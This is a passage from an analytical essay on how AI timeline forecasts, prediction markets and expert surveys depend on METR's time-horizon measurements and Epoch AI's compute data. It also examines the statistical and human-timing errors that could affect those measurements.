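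This method gave similar dates, with medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts that, after the time-horizon method peaked around 2027, the forecasters "tried some other stuff that also peaked in 2027" and named the scenario accordingly. But the methods overlap heavily. RE-Bench's tasks are part of METR's time-horizon suite, and the largest of the seven gaps is an increase in time horizon, from RE-Bench's tasks to ones that take a person about a month. To estimate how many months this increase would take, Lifland and Jurkovic started with the same METR doubling times as in the first method and gave the same odds that the doublings would speed up.

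Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to about 42 months, and METR's data informed nearly two-thirds of that total. The time-horizon gap accounts for 18 months. Lifland estimated another three months, for handling large codebases, from METR's tasks, and six more, for working without automatic feedback, partly from METR's RE-Bench. For the gap in cost and speed, he considered Epoch AI's figures on falling AI prices but expected future prices to follow a trend more like the one on RE-Bench.

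Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who supplied their own numbers for the second method, relied on the time horizon much less than Lifland did. It accounted for under 13 of the roughly 75 months in their forecast, and their median date was 2032. An error in METR's doubling time would therefore have changed their forecast less.

The methods also shared assumptions unrelated to METR. In May 2025, Lifland corrected how the model treated diminishing returns to research, which made the first method's median 13 months later and the second's eight months later. Both medians had been too early for the same reason, so comparing them had not revealed the error.

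Forecasts can also agree by chance. METR extrapolated its recent trend and got a one-month time horizon in 2027, the same year in which the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project called this "kind of a coincidence". Its milestone was harder to reach than METR's, but it also put more weight on accelerating progress, and the two differences cancelled out.

### Whether METR's graph produced the date

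Kokotajlo has said that he and his coauthors had formed their views on timelines and mostly finished writing AI 2027 before METR published its graph. If so, the graph played no part in the choice of 2027. This is plausible, since METR's paper came out in March 2025 and AI 2027 in April.

If the account is right, the scenario's 2027 date can't be the result of a mistake in how METR timed its human workers. The scenario would then be partly independent of METR's data, and serious errors in that data would be less reason to discard the scenario than to discard the calculation published beside it.

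The calculation depended on the graph, but it was a weak test of the scenario's date, because forecasters who already expected 2027 chose the numbers that METR's data couldn't determine. There is no sign that they deliberately chose numbers to fit that date, but their expectations could have influenced them. When the AI Futures Project revised its later model in 2026, it acknowledged that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

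A view formed before March 2025 may still have depended on METR's earlier work, because RE-Bench already existed and Jurkovic worked at METR. How much either influenced the scenario is unknown.

The group became less independent over the year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that his intuitions still favoured earlier dates than the new AI Futures Model predicted. He had nonetheless moved his forecast later, mostly following the model, which relied on METR's time horizons.

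### The compute forecast and its reuse

AI 2027 also needed a forecast of how many chips companies would have. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. It assumed that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient, which was Epoch AI's historical trend, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean based the second rate on the expansion plans of TSMC, which packages the chips, and SK Hynix, which makes their memory.

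Over three years, the first rate multiplies computing power by about 2.5 and the second by about 4.5, so Epoch's trend contributes less of the growth. Dean also found that trend consistent with the reported performance of Nvidia's upcoming chips. Dean estimated who owned the existing chips using ranges from Epoch, spending figures from the research firm Omdia and the companies' announced budgets. Dean's projection that the leading company's share would roughly triple or quadruple was more speculative.

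The timelines model's forecast date for a superhuman coder was not very sensitive to compute. When Lifland updated the model's compute schedule in May 2025, the first method's median did not change and the second's moved by two months.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws heavily on Dean's forecast for the growth of global computing power. The Europe 2031 forecast takes China's present share, about 11% when measured by electrical power, from Epoch's database of chip owners, and China's future share from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. Someone comparing Epoch, AI 2027 and Europe 2031 might therefore treat them as three separate forecasts of computing power, although all three contain Epoch's work.

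Europe 2031 added new evidence. It assumed slower growth than Dean had and checked the resulting forecast against the number of machines that can print the most advanced chips. If half of those machines' capacity went to AI, they could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI computing between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast of about 370. This check can rule out an impossible forecast, but it would not catch one that was only moderately too high.

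### Joining the two families

The AI Futures Model kept the older family's central idea, that AI reaches a milestone when effective compute reaches a required level. Its developers set that level using METR's time horizons, which they thought were better evidence than the earlier comparisons with the brain.

They first simulated how effective compute had grown over the years METR's data cover, which let them match each AI model's time horizon to an amount of effective compute as well as to a release date. They then extended the relationship between effective compute and time horizon to the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, which gave them the effective compute required. The rest of their forecasting model simulated when a company would reach that amount.

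The AI Futures Model extends METR's graph by effective compute rather than by date. In the model, a chip shortage slows the growth of effective compute and delays the milestone, while help from AI in research brings it forward. Extending the graph by date would have been simpler, but the line would continue at the same slope even if chips ran short.

The developers called METR's suite the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and thought its trend would probably hold for at least a few more years. They had other methods for setting the required level, including Cotra's, and wanted to use more than one, but ran out of time before the launch.

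Kokotajlo agreed that METR's trend was the best single source of evidence but was uneasy about relying on it so much. The people METR timed on longer tasks seemed more skilled than those on shorter ones. METR's curve-fitting could also give an AI a shorter time horizon after it had improved. Kokotajlo would have preferred a record of how much AI speeds up programmers, and the group began to use such a record in 2026.

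Judgment still strongly influenced the date. Kokotajlo's version of the model assumed each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last, and its median for the Automated Coder was 2029. The median was 2034 with steady exponential growth and all other settings unchanged. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) warned that there was little data on exactly how fast the growth would accelerate.

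### A version without time horizons

That sensitivity was one reason Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, built a model without them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Two equations describe it:

growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

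Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. People work only on what AI can't do, so when AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and when AI can do 99%, each gets 100 times as much. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as effective compute, C × S, grows. It reaches one half when effective compute equals E, and v sets how steeply it rises.

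Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If AI could already do half of AI research, the top of Kwa's range, reaching 99% would require about 1,000 times more effective compute with the most favourable value of v and about 240 million times more with the least favourable. At 13-fold a year, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, before counting AI's help with research or any slowdown in chip supply. The date therefore depends heavily on v, for which Kwa had no direct measurement.

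The compute growth in Kwa's model is consistent with Epoch's estimates until 2029 and approximates the AI Futures Model's series after 2030. The other parameters were "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and put little weight on the exact date.

Kwa's model gave a median of 2032 for 99% automation, and Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence because it shows that a forecaster can arrive at the early 2030s without using time horizons as an input. It is weaker as independent confirmation of the AI Futures Model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of that model, so an error in their shared structure or guesses would affect both.

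METR's and Epoch's data may also be less independent than they look. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as depending on compute and algorithms, with algorithmic progress itself depending on compute for experiments. It argues that growth in compute drove METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If so, the two trends are not separate reasons to expect fast progress to continue, because a shortage of chips would slow both. They would still be separate measurements, so an error in METR's timing of people would not affect Epoch's count of operations.

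### The inputs side by side

Four of the ten forecasts below use METR's measurements directly, and at least six use Epoch's figures. Three use Cotra's training requirement, including Cotra's own forecast. Every forecast also relies on at least one important number or assumption that no dataset could supply.

| Forecast | Date | Data used | Role of the data | Set by judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
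| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Estimates of computation in the brain and in evolution | Set the training requirement | How much to trust each comparison |
| Davidson | June 2023 | Cotra's training requirement | Sets the compute needed for AGI | Gap between partial and full automation |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | Cotra's training requirement; Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra | End point and starting point | Limit on gains from better algorithms |
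| Lifland and Jurkovic, first method | April 2025 | METR's time horizons | Starting point and doubling time | Time horizon needed; whether doublings speed up |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, second method | April 2025 | RE-Bench; METR's time horizons; Epoch's price data | Starting date and size of several gaps | Remaining gaps; whether doublings speed up |
| Dean | April 2025 | Epoch's chip data; Omdia's spending figures; suppliers' plans | Growth rate and current ownership | Leading company's future share |
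| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | November 2025 | METR's time horizons; Epoch's compute trends | Trend to explain, and its main cause | That AI can't accelerate indefinitely through software alone |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | December 2025 | METR's time horizons | Set the effective compute for an Automated Coder | Time horizon needed; how much growth accelerates |
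| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | Epoch's compute growth; the AI Futures Model's later series | Compute available each year | Most other parameters |
| Europe 2031 | Undated | Dean's forecast; Epoch's chip-owner data | Global growth and China's current share | How much growth slows |

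## Forecasting platforms and surveys of forecasters

People who forecast on a platform or answer a survey rarely publish their calculations, so their inputs are harder to trace than a model's. But platforms must state in advance how they will resolve each question, and for several questions about 2026 they will use figures from METR or Epoch AI.

### Questions that METR and Epoch settle

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project invited people to take a survey it had designed with AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The survey included questions about the doubling time of METR's time horizon and the highest ECI score. Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, opened markets with the same rules.

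To resolve Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the judge fits a straight line to the logarithms of models' time horizons and calculates the doubling time from the slope. The line includes only models that had the longest time horizon of any model when they came out, and only those from the 12 months up to the latest such release. A mistake about one model has a limited effect because the line uses several. If METR had overestimated every time horizon by the same percentage, the line would be higher but no steeper, so the answer wouldn't change. The answer would be wrong if the percentage error grew or shrank as tasks got longer.

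Revising the data can also change the slope. One trader noticed that TH1.1 had raised the figures for late 2025 and expected this to make growth in 2026 look slower. Suppose the longest time horizon rises sixteenfold in a year, doubling every three months. If METR then raises the starting figure by half and leaves the final one unchanged, the rise is less than elevenfold and the doubling time is 3.5 months. Traders were betting on ranges half a month wide, so the revision would change who won even though no model had changed.

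The rule also works if METR stops reporting, though not very well. A participant calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the judge would have used seven earlier record-holders and got 3.7 months. That answer for 2026 would have come almost entirely from models released in 2025.

If METR replaces its tasks, the judge uses the new suite, provided it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who has the final say on the survey's questions, has to decide whether TH2 qualifies. His own forecasts also rely on METR's data. Lifland sensibly stayed anonymous on the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he was settling its questions, but his view of METR's data can still influence a model, a survey and a market.

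The rule in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gives the judge more discretion. If Epoch changes its method or rescales the index, the judge uses the latest official scores. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the judge can adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The market needs this clause because Epoch could add five points to every model's score, which would be enough to move the answer into the next range without changing how any two models compare.

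Metaculus had a simpler question in the 2026 prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, the answer is yes if METR estimates during 2026 that a model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. A model that had this ability but that METR never tested wouldn't count. In April, traders on Manifold's copy, which resolves according to Metaculus's decision, put the chance at 86%. One trader preferred to bet that the question couldn't be settled, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy and METR might not bother to report.

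METR reported on 8 May that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an estimated 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That met the condition, but an estimate 4% lower would not have.

METR's staff had doubted that they could settle questions like these. In late 2025 Nikola, a METR employee, asked colleagues how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and might not be confident enough to publish a number.

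A trader soon pasted the poll into the comments on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* as relevant evidence. At one point the prices in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a 71% chance of passing 16 hours and a 23% chance of passing 32, close to what METR's staff had said. The match adds little support to either forecast, because both groups could extrapolate from METR's earlier measurements and the traders could also read the poll.

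A platform can avoid relying on one organisation. For Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, the market's creator would accept results from OpenAI, METR or other large AI organisations. Results from anyone else would count if the creator was more than 90% confident they were accurate. A flaw in METR's suite would have mattered less to this market, but traders had to trust the creator's judgment more.

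### Being right about a benchmark

AI Digest's earlier survey, on progress in 2025, shows how much a good score proves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of its 421 participants with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, METR's AI research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
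| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The two closest forecasts were for the benchmarks METR and Epoch AI had built. But the RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. If so, the forecasters correctly predicted the published number but underestimated what AI could do.

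The survey's revenue question gave every forecaster the same outdated figure. It put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Epoch AI instead assumed that forecasters expected revenue to triple at most, which would have given $19.2 billion. Depending on which assumption is used, the outdated figure accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue. The rest arose because forecasters did not expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold.

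Half of the participants expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. The AI Futures Project remarked that the participants' roughly accurate benchmark forecasts "would naively indicate" that AI was on track for that date. However, the scores don't support early dates over late ones, because participants who expected the milestone after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

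Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect general AI to take decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how well they think high benchmark scores predict the ability to do real work, which questions about the next score cannot settle.

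### When general AI will arrive

The best-known platform questions about general AI use other criteria. The Metaculus question open since 2020 requires a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on set tests of knowledge and programming. *Forecasting AGI* describes a looser Manifold question, which requires AI to be able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Neither question resolves on METR or Epoch data, so an error in METR's time horizon could affect people's forecasts but not how the questions resolve.

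It is hard to know how many of these forecasters rely on METR or Epoch. Traders in the METR markets cite METR constantly, as expected, because its results determine the payouts. For forecasts of AI more generally, the best written record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of panellists' explanations for their answers. Its overview is qualitative and describes what the panellists thought would speed AI up or slow it down. It would be more useful here to know how many panellists cited METR's chart and whether they gave earlier dates than the others.

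Some dashboards average forecasts from several platforms' general-AI questions into one date. This reduces noise from small markets, but the questions are about different events. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the different criteria could explain why Manifold and Metaculus gave different probabilities. If one platform's question requires a system that can also assemble a model car and another's covers purely intellectual work, the average of their dates doesn't forecast either event.

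Averaging also makes the platforms look more independent than they are. Manifold copies questions from Metaculus and AI Digest, so its traders can look up the forecasts made there. In the doubling-time market, one trader linked to another METR market as an "arbitrage opportunity". Such trades make prices more consistent and perhaps more accurate, but someone who has seen one price then learns less from the other. A dashboard that treats these prices as independent will therefore understate the error of its average.

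### Whom forecasters trust

Before METR published its chart, many people deferred to the same forecaster on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss the risks of AI, answered a survey about whose views on timelines they deferred to. Respondents most often named their own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky had highly correlated views, so people who named different experts might still have been relying on similar arguments.

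The respondents were volunteers, and nobody asked them how much weight they gave each name. The survey probably also missed some deference, because the people respondents named may themselves have deferred to others. Still, it shows that Cotra's influence went beyond the models that borrowed her estimate of training compute, and that forecasts from this community could have been correlated well before METR published its first time horizons.

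The people who measure AI, forecast it and organise surveys about it also overlap. Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey and now works at METR. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, how AI that speeds up AI research would affect society. METR has good reason to ask what its measurements imply, but it was both a source of the data and a sponsor of forecasts based on such data.

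### Dates from outside the circle

If METR's and Epoch's data were the main reason for early dates, people who pay less attention to those data should give later ones. The surveys do show a large gap:

| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| 421 participants in AI Digest's survey | Around the end of 2024 | The same | 2030 |
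| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | AI can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two groups forecast nearly the same milestone, but their medians were 17 years apart. METR's time horizons can't have caused the gap, because both groups answered before METR published them. METR's RE-Bench and Epoch's data on compute already existed when AI Digest ran its survey, so they may have had some influence on the answers.

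Selection is a likelier explanation. AI Digest found participants mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and three-quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence above 10%. The 59 people in the February survey were attending a summit on existential risk, and half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036. Someone who expects general AI in 2100 is less likely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and so to attend the summit, which may partly explain why the attendees agreed.

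LEAP's panel is broader. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts comprised 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. By spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Because of the remaining 20%, the gap is wider than the table suggests. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which falls around 2057 or 2058. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The institute's next two waves, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt mainly with the consequences of AI.

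These experts knew of METR's work, because the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also asked them when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability on METR's measure. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Both groups therefore expected AGI about two decades after AI could reliably do a day's programming. Since most of their wait for AGI comes after that milestone, correcting an error in METR's doubling time would probably change their AGI dates much less than it would change the AI Futures Project's.

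The wording of a question can also produce a gap. The median forecast in the 2023 survey of researchers was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The dates also depend on how analysts calculate them. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must use judgment both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

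LEAP's milestone also depends on what the panellists themselves will say, and AGI might exist for some time before most of them agreed that it did. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier LEAP question for mixing beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and is sure that everyone will recognise it if it happens. If asked for the most likely share of the panel that will report rapid progress, this person should answer zero. Reading that answer as the chance of rapid progress would be badly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the results but maintained that the main findings stood.

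People outside the circle may also give late dates because they underestimate how fast AI is improving. Their record on short-term questions supports this explanation. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters discussed long-term risks and also answered 38 questions that would resolve by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's estimates with the inputs to Epoch's own model. The two differed most on how fast spending would grow and algorithms would improve, partly because Epoch used research published after the tournament closed.

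Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR's Mythos result came close to that before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. LEAP's experts later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

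Revenue and mathematical proofs do not depend on METR's tasks, so an inflated time horizon can't explain these misses. The misses suggest that many people outside the circle shared a separate error, which led them to forecast AI's abilities too late. They don't show that the same people's AGI dates are wrong by a similar amount. Most of the time until those dates is the two decades that the panel expects between reliable day-long programming and AGI, which none of the short-term questions tested.

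## How large the errors in METR's time horizons could be

An error in METR's measurements can affect a forecast by distorting the level of the time horizons or their growth rate. An error in the level changes how close AI seems to a milestone, while an error in the growth rate throws the forecast off further with each year of extrapolation.

METR and several outside analysts have tried to measure the errors in both the level of the time horizons and their doubling time. The level is uncertain by a factor of two or more. The doubling time, about four months for recent models, seems more certain, but nearly everyone who checked it used METR's own tasks and human completion times, so they could all have missed a bias in those data.

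### From human times to a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave this reason and reported that this time strongly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

The 228 tasks in TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable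 measurement.

Each AI then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each AI separately, METR fits this curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has only four times the influence of a family of one.

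Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon for any success rate p:

time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% time horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, so its 50% time horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. With a β of 1, the 80% time horizon would be three hours. The 50% and 80% time horizons come from the same fitted curve, and Thomas Kwa warns against treating them as independent estimates in his note on the method for METR. If an AI gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve can flatten and the AI's 80% time horizon can fall.

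When METR runs an AI eight times on one task, it learns less than it would from eight independent attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR therefore can't make up for a shortage of tasks by running more attempts.

METR calculates a confidence interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon.

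### Errors in the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had been penalising large values of β and so making every curve slightly too shallow. This overstated the 50% time horizons of the strongest AIs and understated those of the weakest. Alexander Barry, who audited the method for METR that month, reports that the correction lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

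The mistake therefore raised the trend and made it slightly steeper. The longest time horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings. Lowering the latest figure by 20% removes a third of a doubling, so the mistake would have made the doubling time look about 4% too short.

Barry also tested whether the logistic curve was the right shape. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Such failures are so unlikely under a steep curve that the software fits a shallower one, which crosses 50% at too long a task length. To show the effect, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time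 horizon nearly doubled. Kokotajlo had complained about the same oddity.

Across a range of reasonable curves, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% time horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives to METR's curve gave a lower 50% time horizon. The choice of curve mattered less for other AIs, because Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the limit of what the suite could measure and METR had few harder tasks to fit its curve to. Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with a single slope for all AIs did best.

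All of these curves assume that difficulty rises with human time in the same way for short and long tasks. METR's formula treats going from 3 minutes to 30 as the same increase in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the time by ten. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated how difficulty rises with human time from the results of 26 AIs. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, but that METR's assumption was close to correct outside that range. Their version predicted unseen results better than the single-slope curve on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it did better for AIs with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those time horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, while the curves for the strongest AIs hardly changed.

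This affects any trend that starts in 2023, when the best AIs were in the flat stretch. Going from 3 to 30 minutes counts as 3.3 doublings on METR's chart, but it may have taken a smaller gain in ability than the next 3.3 doublings did. Nobody knows whether there is a similar stretch beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks. If there is, time horizons could rise quickly with little improvement in AI. With a steep stretch, the trend would seem to stall while AI kept improving.

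Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record relative ability on software tasks well, even if its hours are only roughly right. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, which would make it hard to say whether AI is improving exponentially. A forecaster can still use METR's scale if the milestone is a point on it, but then has to specify which point.

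### Errors in the human times

The human times are rough. Barry estimated for METR that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR relies most on researchers' estimates for the longest tasks. It had measured human times for 43% of the tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but for only 16% (5 of 31) in TH1.1.

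Random errors in METR's task lengths tend to inflate the longest time horizons. The tasks that METR lists as its longest will include some whose length it overestimated, and an AI that solves one of those gets credit for a longer task than it did. Barry tried to remove this effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the time horizons rose, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%. But the added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent time horizons by 10–15%.

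Counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons instead. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR uses only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises time horizons by 28–47%. Kwa explained for METR that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, which is fair, though it can hardly apply to every failure. If the two corrections simply multiply, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon would be between 23% lower and 10% higher than METR's figure.

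ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Time horizons would then be off by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A uniform error doesn't change the slope of the trend.

Kwa argued in the note for METR that even errors that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. The tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If METR's errors grew steadily with length, until it overestimated the length of the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest, that would add one false doubling to the 13, and the doubling time would be only 8% too short.

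This works for the long-run trend, but forecasters increasingly rely on the last year or two, which cover fewer doublings. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most long tasks have no measured times. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had a time horizon of 101 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the following February. That is 2.8 doublings, at about 3 months each. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks enough to double Claude Opus 4.6's figure, the true number would be 1.8 doublings, at 4.7 months each.

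METR may also have introduced a bias in the opposite direction by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish sooner. The harder tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones, so recent time horizons would be too low and true progress would be faster than METR's trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this from the public data and asked METR for the figures. Until someone tests it, the finding that doubling times barely change covers only the errors that people have been able to simulate.

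### Errors from the choice of tasks

Barry thought the choice of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis. Because so few tasks cover such a wide range, a time horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length. This effect is often a factor of two in each direction, and METR's confidence intervals include it.

METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks and asked that nobody train on them. When Barry removed the public tasks for METR, most 50% time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts on four of those tasks, up from 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

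Training on the published tasks would explain this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks gave no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, and RE-Bench consists of such problems. The result was therefore probably genuine, but a handful of tasks of one type had added nearly five hours to the time horizon. Removing the public tasks and correcting for noise in the human times lowers the estimate to about 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of METR's interval.

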